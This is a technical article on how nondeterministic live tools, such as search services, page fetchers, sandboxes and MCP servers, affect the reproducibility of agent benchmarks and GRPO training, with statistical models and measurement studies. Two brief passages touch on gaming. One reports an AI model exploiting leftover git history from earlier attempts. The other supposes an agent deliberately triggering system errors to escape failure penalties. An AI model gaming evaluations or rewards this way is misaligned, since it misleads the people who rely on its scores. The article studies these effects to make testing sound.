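# Nondeterministic live tools and the reproducibility of agent training and evaluation

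## What live tools are and why their results vary

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools include web search engines, programs that download web pages, online services such as flight databases, and sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where the agent can run code. Many of these are live tools, meaning their results depend on an outside system that the experimenter does not control. A search company can re-rank its results overnight, a site can delete a page, and the maintainers of a software package can release a new version. Researchers use live tools in both training and testing agents, and both depend on comparing attempts. If the same tool call returns different results in different attempts, part of the difference between those attempts comes from the tool.

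### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two bridges opened first. The model writes a tool call, giving the name of a tool (search) and its arguments (the text of the query). Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads. The model then writes its next call, perhaps to open one of the listed pages, and this repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit. Every result is an input to all later steps, so a small difference early on can lead the agent to make different calls later. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns.

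The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompt, tools and limits. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, including all its calls and results. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading each rollout. Its score is most often pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves when it attempts each one once. Reinforcement learning uses similar grades for training. The model produces rollouts, a reward scores each one (often 1 for success and 0 for failure), and the training program adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Some methods, such as GRPO, score each rollout relative to others of the same task.

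### A tool as a function

Traditional software testing expects a fixed input to give a fixed output, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and much writing about agents extends that expectation to tools. *WebThinker* (2025), which presents an agent that searches and reads the web, describes its search engine as a component that retrieves pages based on a query. The web content in its equations changes as the agent searches and clicks, but the equations have no symbol for the day of the search or the condition of the search service. In effect the result $r$ depends on the arguments $a$ alone:

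$$r = f(a)$$

For a calculator this is true. For a live tool a better description is

$$r = f(a, s, d, \varepsilon)$$

Here $s$ is hidden state, meaning everything that affects the result but does not appear in the call, such as the caller's location and account, files already in the sandbox, and the memory available. The date $d$ stands for the condition of the outside world at the time of the call, and $\varepsilon$ is chance, such as which of a company's servers handles the request. The experimenter can record the date but usually cannot see the hidden state of someone else's service.

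Drift is lasting change in what a tool returns, and enters through $d$. Short-term variation is the difference between identical calls made at nearly the same time, and enters through $s$ and $\varepsilon$. Repeating a test ten times in one afternoon will average out much of the short-term variation, but it cannot reveal drift, because the web is the same for all ten runs.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply the same idea to a whole test, writing the score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. They list latency, rate limits and unstable responses as environmental sources of variance, and observe that benchmarks do not quantify them. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) make it one of their conditions for a deterministic environment that repeated queries with identical parameters give consistent results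 "within a declared staleness bound", which permits drift as long as the provider declares how much. They also separate consistency from correctness, since a service can consistently return the same wrong price.

### Where the variation comes from

Web search results change when people add, edit or remove pages and when the search service updates its ranking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that sends every query through Tavily, a hosted search service with an undisclosed index and ranking model. The same query can return different snippets, a different order and even different source sites on different days. Tavily can update its ranking without notice, so an experimenter cannot tell whether the ranking or the web changed. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of visual search tasks, has the same problem because it uses Google results bought through Serper,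 which offers no fixed version of the ranking. Its agents receive only the top three results, so they no longer see a page that drops from third place to fourth, even if the page itself has not changed.

Some of this variation is deliberate. Ding and Wang point to engines that shuffle their top results for diversity, and to personalisation and A/B tests (experiments that show different users different versions), all of which suit human visitors. Results also depend on location. According to Microsoft's documentation for a current Bing product, *Grounding with Bing Search*, a caller who specifies an unlisted market gets the nearest match from an internal mapping that is "subject to change". The problem predates language-model agents. *An IR-based Evaluation Framework for Web Search Query Segmentation* (2011) based its main results on a local text-search system, partly because the changing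 web behind Bing's programming interface posed "a serious replicability issue".

After searching, an agent usually tries to open a page, which may not load. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compares search services using a page-fetching tool that times out after 15 seconds and reads at most 2 megabytes. A site that responds in 14 seconds once and 16 seconds the next time therefore gives one rollout a document and another an error. The experiment records these errors as failed fetches, so readers can find them. Sites also block programs they take for bots. The maintainers of ToolRegistry Hub, a library of agent tools, first deprecated its Bing search tool because of frequent bot detection and then deleted it (*Bing Search (Removed)*).

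Rate limits, which cap how many calls a service will accept, make results depend on how many calls the experimenter makes. Many tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, download software from outside registries. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, notes that running the benchmark at scale easily hits the registries' limits. An agent that gets its package when it works alone may be refused when hundreds of copies work in parallel. The Laguna developers added automatic retries for services they knew to be flaky. Outages and slowdowns at the provider also make results vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally, without formal measurement, that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic.

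Earlier calls can also change the results of later ones. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past changes to the code) left by previous attempts. Leftover files or exhausted memory can instead make several attempts fail together. A tester can prevent this in a sandbox by starting every rollout from a clean copy, but may have no way to reset an outside service that stores a caller's session.

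Drift reaches coding tasks mainly through package versions. An installation command that names no version fetches the newest one available, so a task that worked when its author checked it can break months later. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "task drift" in *Benchmarks as Software*, and they also use the term for changes in public online services and web content. Such a change can break the reference solution, the known correct answer that comes with the task, and agents then can't fairly be blamed for failing. The Laguna developers encountered this drift in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair bugs in real software. The published dataset is rarely updated, and running it unmodified leads to mismatched dependencies.

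Memory and time limits are a less obvious source of variation, because two testers can declare the same limit and enforce it differently. A container, the usual form of sandbox, has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set the two to the same value, so a momentary spike could end an attempt, while the sandbox provider behind the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard allowed brief excesses. In the task bn-fit-modify, which asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on one another), some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and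 never reach the limit. Buchanan and colleagues add that two common systems for running sandboxes, Docker and Daytona, differ in how they enforce memory limits, isolate files and expose networks. These differences need not change from day to day, so each laboratory may get steady results on its own machines that still differ from another laboratory's.

### A tool that disappeared: the Bing Search APIs

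Interfaces also change, and providers sometimes withdraw them altogether. The Bing Search APIs let a program send a query to Microsoft's search engine and read back the ranked results. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close them (PPC Land, 2025). Its notice set the date at 11 August 2025 and warned that existing instances would be "decommissioned completely". Microsoft's developer documentation now lists the "public" APIs as retired on that day. The word "public" may matter, since Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) passed on reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

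Microsoft directed everyone else to a different kind of service, Grounding with Bing Search, which passes search results to a model running on Azure. The developer receives the model's written answer, with citations and a link to the query. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers have no access to the raw content. A researcher therefore cannot pass the search results to their own agent or keep a copy of them.

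*WebThinker* shows how live tools can make a published result hard to reproduce. Its agent, built on the open model QwQ-32B, solved 48.5% of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using the top ten results from the Bing API set to US English. A note dated 30 May 2025 on the project's code page, sunnynexus's *WebThinker* (2025), announces support for Google search through Serper and warns of the Bing API's upcoming retirement. Anyone who reruns the agent with Serper gets Google's ranking of a later version of the web. A different score could come from the new search engine, changes to the web over time or the model's own randomness, and an outside group has little hope of separating these causes without saved copies of Bing's original results.

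### Variation that comes from the model

Two rollouts of the same task would usually differ even if the tool always returned the same result for the same call. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

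A model's output often varies even when its settings are deterministic. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, with identical prompts and deterministic settings, gpt-4o-mini still gave distinct outputs about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b about a tenth. These were short, single exchanges without tools, so the cause lay in how the models were served. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter that order. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies changes in batch size as load varies as the primary reason nearly all model services are nondeterministic. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges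 from there.

Engineers can remove this numerical variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable outputs, even at temperatures above zero, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Users of commercial models mostly lack that option, and they also face other hidden changes, including the silent model updates listed in *Belief-State Engine* (2026). Even a fully deterministic model will write something different if the search engine returns a different page. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) gives the changing internet and the nondeterministic model as two reasons its results can't be reproduced exactly.

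In a finished rollout, variation from the tool is hard to separate from variation from the model. A chance difference in the model's wording produces a different query, which returns different results even from a stable search engine. To isolate the tool's variation, an experimenter has to repeat the identical call without the model.

### Repeating a run, repeating a score, comparing two agents

The strictest form of reproducibility is repeating a run exactly, with the same calls, results and tokens, which a developer needs to see a failure happen again. This requires controlling both the model and the tool. *When Search Agents Should Ask* calls exact repetition unachievable for a complete trajectory that goes through Tavily. It can be easier to make only part of a run repeatable. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, uses live search in its scoring, so the same agent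 output could get different scores on different dates. The benchmark stores each search reply under its query, parameters and date filter, so a later run that uses the stored replies gets the same evidence.

A looser aim is to get the same score again, within a known margin, even if the rollouts differ in every detail. Benchmark designers try to support this by choosing questions whose answers stay true. DiscoBench asks about stable facts, and *VistaHop* includes an explicit date in any question whose answer could change. This keeps the answer key valid but doesn't keep the difficulty constant. *VistaHop* acknowledges that changes in rankings and page availability may make searching harder. A score can therefore fall even when the agent has not changed.

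Comparing two agents fairly requires the same conditions for both, even if those conditions never recur. *When Search Agents Should Ask* therefore recommends running all the agents within one short period, and *Belief-State Engine* ran any two methods it compared on the same day. This limits drift, but short-term variation can still affect one agent more than the other by chance, and only repeated runs will average that out.

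A perfectly repeatable test can still be unfair. A sandbox that always kills containers at the same tight resource limit will, on bn-fit-modify, fail every model that begins by installing large packages. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test either lean or resource-heavy strategies, but objects to reporting a single score without the limits. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use version numbers to indicate whether scores remain comparable. When the first number rises, as in version 4.0, the agent's environment has changed and testers must rerun their agents. When the second rises, they only need to regrade the old rollouts, and when the third rises, the old scores remain valid. The maintainers count pinning a moving dependency as a third-number change, which is reasonable if they catch the problem early but doubtful if the dependency had already broken the task for some agents on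 the leaderboard.

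## How variation in tools enters a test score and a training signal

When an agent's score changes between two dates, the cause may be the agent, the tools or chance. A simple statistical model separates these causes and shows whose effects a tester can reduce by repeating the test. Much of the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where the training program compares rollouts instead of agents.

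### A score as ability, shared shift and noise

Let $S_d$ be the score an agent gets on a fixed set of tasks on date $d$. Then

$$S_d = \mu + \delta_d + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's true ability, meaning the score it would average over many dates. The shift $\delta_d$ raises or lowers the score of every run on date $d$, and $e$ is noise that is independent between runs. The equation also works for setups if $d$ stands for one laboratory's choice of sandbox, memory limit and search backend. Drift enters through $\delta_d$, while short-term variation can enter through either $\delta_d$ or $e$. For example, random timeouts on one request in a hundred contribute to $e$, but a search service that is slow all evening changes $\delta_d$ because it affects every run that evening.

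The size of the shift depends partly on how the tester counts failures. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per question and recorded timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because deployed agents also face these failures. Under that rule, a slowdown at the provider lowers the agent's accuracy.

Laboratory scientists use the same decomposition. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* builds its basic model from a general mean, a laboratory component of bias and an error term. Repeatability conditions hold every influence constant, while reproducibility conditions let some or all of them vary. Ten runs in one afternoon measure repeatability, but someone who plans to rerun a published agent next spring needs to know about reproducibility. The standard assumes that everyone measures "exactly the identical item", which is doubtful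 for web tasks. If the best source for an answer has gone offline, the task is arguably different and harder, and part of $\delta_d$ is then a real change in the test. The value of $\mu$ also depends on which dates one chooses to count as average conditions.

### What more runs can reduce

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the agent attempts each one ten times on the same day, and every attempt has a 0.5 chance of success. An attempt scores 0 or 1, so its variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Averaging 1,000 independent attempts gives a sampling error of

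$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose that the shift varies between dates with a standard deviation of 2 points. Independent variances add, so the total error is $\sqrt{1.58^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.5 points. With a hundred runs per task the sampling error falls to 0.5, but the total only falls to about 2.1. Unlimited runs on that day would still leave 2 points.

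The tester cannot see this from the runs, because all of them contain the same shift. The standard error calculated from their scatter is about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the score. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, that interval contains $\mu$ only 78% of the time. With a hundred runs per task, the interval shrinks to about one point either side and contains $\mu$ only 37% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations where the shared influences were the prompt wording and the choice of judge model. The usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew, because the variance from those shared influences did not shrink.

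Adding tasks doesn't help either if the shift affects all of them equally. For a fixed total number of attempts, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks with fewer attempts at each. In their example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty. This advice follows from a formula that accounts for the difficulty of tasks and the inconsistency of the agent, but not for a shift that all the runs share. If the problem affects only some tasks, such as six that depend on a website that is down, a larger and more varied set of tasks will reduce its effect on the score.

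Spreading the runs over several dates reduces the error from the shift. Messing's formula divides each source of variance by the number of times the test samples it, so ten dates with one run each, still 1,000 attempts in all, would have a total error of $\sqrt{2^2/10 + 1.58^2}$, or about 1.7 points. This assumes the shifts are independent. Ten consecutive days after a search company changes its ranking all share that change, so they count as far fewer than ten independent dates.

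Real tasks also differ in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average variance of an attempt is then 1/6, and the sampling error for 1,000 attempts is about 1.3 points. Generalising beyond these 100 tasks also requires including the error from the choice of tasks, which is 2.9 points here. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and calls the variation between a model's answers to one question prediction noise. Wang's notation treats the agent's environment as an implicit part of the question, which suits a fixed sandbox but not a live tool, where the same question has a different environment each month.

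All of these results follow from the equation, but the 2-point shift is an assumption, and only data can show the real size. Shifts between setups can be larger than that, since Anthropic measured a 6-point gap between its most and least generous resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Separating noise from shift requires repeated runs on each of several dates, so that range alone is not enough.

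### Testing two agents at the same time

Testers often care less about $\mu$ than about which of two agents is better. For agents A and B on the same date, the difference between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\delta_A - \delta_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

If the date affects both agents equally, the middle term is zero, and the noise in the difference is about 2.2 points in the running example. If the tester runs the agents on unrelated dates, two independent shifts raise the total error to 3.6 points, and an error of 2.8 points would remain even with unlimited runs. Running the agents together removes the shift from the difference without any extra attempts.

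Miller recommends a related form of pairing, in which both agents answer the same questions and the tester analyses the difference on each one. This removes much of the error caused by differences in question difficulty. Wang gives the example of one model scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's, where the second exam may simply have been easier. The same problem partly applies to agents that attempt the same web questions in different months, because the difficulty can change even though the wording is identical.

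The cancellation depends on both agents using the tool in the same way. Suppose A searches on every task while B answers mostly from memory. A bad day for the search service then lowers A's score and barely affects B's, so A's whole 2-point shift stays in the comparison and the total error is 3.0 points. Two agents that search equally often can also differ. If one receives three results per search and the other ten, a small change in ranking may affect only the first. In general, the variance that remains is

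$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta_A - \delta_B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two shifts and $\rho$ is their correlation. With two shifts of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, 2 points remain, as much as when only one agent depends on the tool. Nobody can derive $\rho$ from the design of the agents. A tester has to estimate it by running the pair on several dates and checking how much the gap between them moves.

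Results from a single date can't reveal a shift that lowers A's chances equally on every task. The paired standard error is calculated from the spread of the per-task differences, and such a shift moves all the differences together without widening that spread. The standard error can therefore be small even when the result favours the wrong agent.

Running both agents on the same day may not be enough, since Anthropic suspects that pass rates vary with the hour. Alternating the agents task by task gives both the same mix of conditions, so an outage during task 17 probably hits both. This makes pairing more effective than Miller's formula implies, because the formula assumes that the random parts of two models' scores are unrelated. However, simultaneous runs can interfere with each other. If both agents use one account, the agent that makes more calls may exhaust the rate limit and cause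 the other to fail, so they need separate and equal allowances.

### GRPO and an outage in the middle of a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes a similar comparison between rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method to train a model on mathematics problems. The training program samples a group of $n$ rollouts of the same task, gives each one a reward $r_i$, and calculates its advantage:

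$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when a rollout fails, training discourages a well-chosen search query along with the mistake that caused the failure. The original model solved its problems in text alone, so differences between its answers came from the model. In an agent's rollouts, some of the differences come from tools, and the formula does not separate these from the differences that come from the model.

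In a group of eight rollouts with four successes, where a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If a search outage turns two of the successes into failures, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The two remaining successes then get an advantage of about +1.73, and all six failures get about −0.58.

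The outage hit only two rollouts but changed all eight advantages. Training now discourages those two rollouts, although their choices were good. The two remaining successes get 73% more weight than before, and the four genuine failures get a milder penalty. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general result in *Explore More, Drift Less*: with $k$ successes in a group of $n$, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. A lone success among eight therefore gets +2.65. If all eight agents searched equally well but the search service returned the crucial page to only one, the update would strongly reinforce whatever that agent happened to do.

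Variants of the formula give different numbers but have the same problem. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web research agent from Alibaba, describes a method that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Under that method, the two affected rollouts still change sign, from +0.5 to −0.25.

An outage that makes every rollout fail does less direct harm. All the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), who train an agent on live web search in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, treat such groups as a cause of unstable training because they weaken the overall signal. These groups become more common when the tool performs badly. On a hard task with a 10% chance of success, a group of eight contains both successes and failures 57% of the time. If poor tool performance halves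 the chance of success to 5%, that figure falls to 34%. Comparing runs made at the same time therefore works less well for training than for test scores, because a shift shared by all eight rollouts can remove the signal altogether.

### When random failures become a bias

The damage to one group can average out over training. If an outage is equally likely to turn any successful rollout into a failure, whatever the agent did, every strategy's expected reward falls by the same proportion, and the better strategies still earn more on average. Such outages make training slower and noisier, but they don't push it toward worse strategies.

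Tool failures can bias training if some behaviour exposes the agent to more of them. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the rollout. A strategy that makes 5 calls and would solve 50% of tasks with perfect tools now solves 47.5%. A more thorough strategy that makes 30 calls and would solve 60% now solves 44.4%. Training would favour the less thorough strategy, even with unlimited data. That is the better strategy if the deployed agent will face the same failure rate, but if its tools will be more reliable, the agent will have learned to stop too early.

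The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them. Both assumptions need checking against logs, and a good agent will often retry or find another source. But failures on this scale do occur. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of coding models, about 16% of early rollouts in an audited sample contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. An independent error rate of only 0.35% per call would produce that figure in rollouts of fifty calls.

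### Masking failed calls

A trainer who knows that a tool call failed can mask the failure, leaving it out of the update calculation. Pu and colleagues already mask the text that tools return, since the model did not write it. Masking a failed call would also leave out the tokens the model wrote to make the call, so the update would neither encourage nor discourage the call. Masking does not correct the reward, however, so in the outage example all the other tokens in the two affected rollouts would still have an advantage of −0.58.

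Several training programs therefore mask the whole rollout. The result depends on when they do so, as the outage example shows:

| Treatment of the two affected rollouts | Two remaining successes | Two affected rollouts | Four genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Scored as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scored as failures, then left out of the update | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
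| Given the average reward of the other six | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Removed before calculating the mean and standard deviation | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |

Pu and colleagues remove the affected rollouts before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, because the false failures would otherwise distort both. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a model that writes chip designs and GPU code, uses the same order. Its training program first retries any failure that appears on a fixed list of system errors, and masks the rollout only if it still has no verdict. The report rejects replacing the missing rewards with the group mean, because this lowers the estimated variance and so inflates the other rollouts' advantages.

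Even early removal does not restore the original +1 and −1, because the task looks harder without the two lost successes. If the outage had hit two failures instead, the remaining successes would get +0.71 and the remaining failures −1.41. These errors cancel out over many groups if outages hit successes and failures equally often, but not if, for example, the obscure pages that hold the right answers also load less reliably.

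Removing a failed rollout is easier than deciding whether the agent or the system caused the failure. An agent can crash its own sandbox, so Pu and colleagues score a rollout as a failure if it exhausts its own memory allowance or times out in an infinite loop. They remove it only when the server reports that it caused the fault. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) argues that rollouts in a group need the same kind of opportunity to execute, and it masks a wider range of failures. It removes rollouts in which the system killed the compiler for lack of memory and those that reached the output length limit. With wider masking, an agent heading for failure could escape the penalty by causing an error. The update would then discourage other kinds of failure but not this one, which could become more common. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they use a heuristic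 to decide what caused a failure. They did not count the removed rollouts or retrain with those rollouts scored as failures, so the size of any bias is unknown.

### Sharing tool results within a group

Another approach is to give rollouts in the same group the same result whenever they make the same call. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group begin with an identical query, and the search service returns an essential page 80% of the time. If the calls are independent, all eight rollouts get the page in only 17% of groups. In nearly all other groups, only some rollouts get it, so the advantages partly reflect luck. If the program makes the call once and shares the result, the rollouts start from the same information, and the remaining differences come from what the agents did with it.

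However, sharing also spreads a bad result to every rollout in the group. In 20% of groups no rollout gets the page, so all eight fail and the model learns nothing from the group. Sharing thus replaces misplaced credit with some wasted groups, which is usually better for training, though storing an error message and returning it eight times would be wasteful. Sharing also stops working as the rollouts diverge, because two agents that word their queries differently get separate results. How often calls match depends on the agent and the task, so both the benefit and the caches that would provide it need to be measured.

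### Drift over a long training run

Slow drift largely cancels within a group because all the rollouts run against nearly the same web. How closely the web matches across rollouts depends on the training system. *Sandman* (2026), on a service that supplies sandboxes for training, describes asynchronous training, in which the model learns from finished groups while other rollouts continue. A group is finished only when its slowest rollout ends, so tool delays can spread the group's rollouts over a longer period.

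Differences in the tools between groups do not cancel. If a model improves by 6 points over a month while web pages going offline make the tasks 6 points harder, its reward curve stays flat and the trainer may wrongly conclude that learning has stopped. Running the original and current models on the same date would reveal the improvement, provided both depend on the tools to a similar degree. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* also raises the concern that a changing environment continually shifts the training data and makes learning less stable.

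Outdated answer keys can do more harm than missing pages. If a page disappears and every rollout fails, the group has no effect on the update. But if the correct answer has changed since someone wrote the task, seven rollouts might search, find the new answer and score 0, while one recalls the old answer without searching and scores 1. That rollout's advantage is +2.65, and the update encourages the model to answer without searching. How often this happens depends on how quickly the facts in the training set change.

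Reusing old rollouts can also bring drift back into the comparison. Singh and colleagues keep the most recent successful rollout for each task and, when every new attempt fails, replace a random member of the group with it. This restores a training signal on hard tasks, but if the new attempts failed because a page had vanished, the group mixes a success on the old web with failures on the new one. In a group of eight, the stored rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 for following a path that no longer exists.

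## Measurements of the tools themselves: repeating the same call

Several studies have made the same call twice, without an agent, to measure how much a tool's output varies. Calls made seconds apart show short-term variation. Calls made weeks apart also show drift, so a study needs both comparisons to separate drift from short-term variation.

### The same Google query twice

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, a paper on a model that writes research reports using web search, made both comparisons. They took 100 search queries and sent each one to Google twice, once with almost no gap between the calls and once with a gap of about a week. They then compared the two lists of results with two metrics. The metric set_same counts the results that appear in both lists, in any order. The metric pos_match counts the positions at which both lists have the same result. If one list is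 A, B, C and the other is A, C, B, set_same is 3 and pos_match is 1. The averages were:

| Results compared | set_same, nearly same time | pos_match, nearly same time | set_same, a week apart | pos_match, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.48 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 5.64 | 6.01 | 2.93 |

After a week, about four of the ten results were different, but more than two already differed between nearly simultaneous calls. Short-term variation was therefore equivalent to about 58% of the week's change. A tester who repeated a search after a week and attributed every difference to changes in the web would overestimate drift by a factor of more than two.

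Counts like these depend on how a program decides that two results are the same. One published example compares two lists of results from a search for the American spy and author E. Howard Hunt. Wikipedia comes first in both lists, and Goodreads moves from fourth place to second. Amazon's author page appears in both, but with a different address and different text, so a simple comparison would count it as two results. The opposite error is also possible, because a page's content can change while its address stays the same.

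### From one call to ten

An agent usually searches several times in one rollout. Suppose a tester repeats, word for word, ten searches from an earlier rollout. If each search has an independent 0.88 chance of returning the same top result, the chance that all ten do so is

$$0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$$

With a week between the two sets of searches, the chance falls to $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%. In a real rollout, the agent's queries could also diverge after the first changed result.

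The 28% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100 queries, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 80% and 93%, which gives a range of 11% to 48% for ten calls. Independence is also doubtful, because the searches in one rollout tend to concern one subject, and some subjects have more stable results than others. Suppose the top result matches 98% of the time in half of all rollouts and 78% of the time in the other half. The average is still 88%, but all ten searches would match in 45% of rollouts. The calculation also covers only the top result, so it overstates how often an agent that reads all ten results would see the same ones again. And it counts every change equally, whether Google swapped two similar encyclopaedia articles or dropped the only page with the answer.

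### Three months later: changed pages, similar verdicts

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, waited longer and checked how the changed pages affected a system that relied on them. Their system uses a language model to judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The model first judges the answer without searching. If it is too uncertain, the system searches for the question through Serper, and the model judges again using the top three results. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict.

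About three months after the original searches, they searched again for 2,000 questions from each of two public question sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They measured the change with Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of results that two lists share by the number of different results in both lists together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of three results score 2/4, or 0.5, if they share two results, and 1/5, or 0.2, if they share only one. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. Taking the order of the results into account as well lowered the averages to 0.30 and 0.24.

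On the same scale, the top-three averages of Shao and colleagues correspond to roughly 0.73 for calls made at nearly the same time and 0.52 for calls made a week apart. The studies used different queries, so their numbers do not form a proper time series. They are consistent with results that vary a good deal even between nearly simultaneous calls, change further within a week, and then change more slowly.

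The verdicts changed much less than the pages. Badshah and colleagues set limits on the judge's uncertainty using the old search results, then applied the same limits to verdicts based on the new ones. On HotpotQA, with the limits set to keep wrong verdicts below 20%, the judge gave a verdict on 74% of answers with the old results and 72% with the new ones, and 18% of its verdicts were wrong both times. Across all settings, the error rate changed by at most about one percentage point, and the share of answers that received a verdict by at most six.

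Two of the paper's examples suggest why. One question asks who voiced the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. All three search results named Johnny Depp, so the judge would still have had the answer if any two had been missing. Another asks which North African country has a plain green flag. Only the top result, a Wikipedia article, mentioned Libya, so losing it could reverse the verdict. The other results were a Facebook post about the flags of Ireland and the Ivory Coast and a Reddit comment about the colour green in Islam.

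The stable error rate is a net figure, however. Badshah and colleagues do not report how many individual verdicts flipped, and if 100 went from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right, the rate would stay the same. They also kept the verdicts that the judge had reached without searching, and these could not change. Both question sets are mostly about settled facts that many websites repeat, so the result may not hold for obscure facts or for answers that change within days.

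### Repeating calls to live tool servers

Agents also use legal databases, weather services and developer tools, often through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to language models in a standard way. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from successful rollouts on 121 live MCP servers. They later repeated the calls from 246 recorded rollouts on the live servers, with no model involved.

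Of the 938 calls counted as completed, 33% returned an identical result, 67% succeeded but returned something different, and four (0.4%) had demonstrably broken because an interface had changed or stored data had vanished. The researchers excluded another 320 calls that failed for reasons they could not identify, because those failures might have been brief network faults rather than lasting damage. They calculate that the share of broken calls would be 26% if all 320 failures were permanent. The measurement itself can also cause failures. An earlier, smaller run lost nine of ten Wikipedia rollouts because its own parallel requests exceeded the rate limit, so the larger study sent each server only one request at a time.

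The results varied widely by domain:

| Domain | Completed calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Industry and business | 41 | 29% |
| Reference and general knowledge | 48 | 27% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
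| Other | 61 | 43% |

Developer tools mostly serve versioned content that people rarely rewrite, while many scientific and government sources return ranked search results. The low figure for law is surprising, since statutes change slowly. Most of the law calls went to one publisher's family of national law servers, some of which always returned identical results, while others almost never did. This suggests that the differences came more from how each server searches or formats its texts than from new legislation, though the study did not test this. Law accounts for 46% of the calls, and without it the overall share of identical results would be about 38%.

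Kamiński and colleagues conclude that scores from live servers would depend on the date and the test topics, and they score agents against recorded results instead. They call all the changed results drift, but they did not repeat the calls immediately to measure short-term variation, so some of the 67% may not be due to the passage of time.

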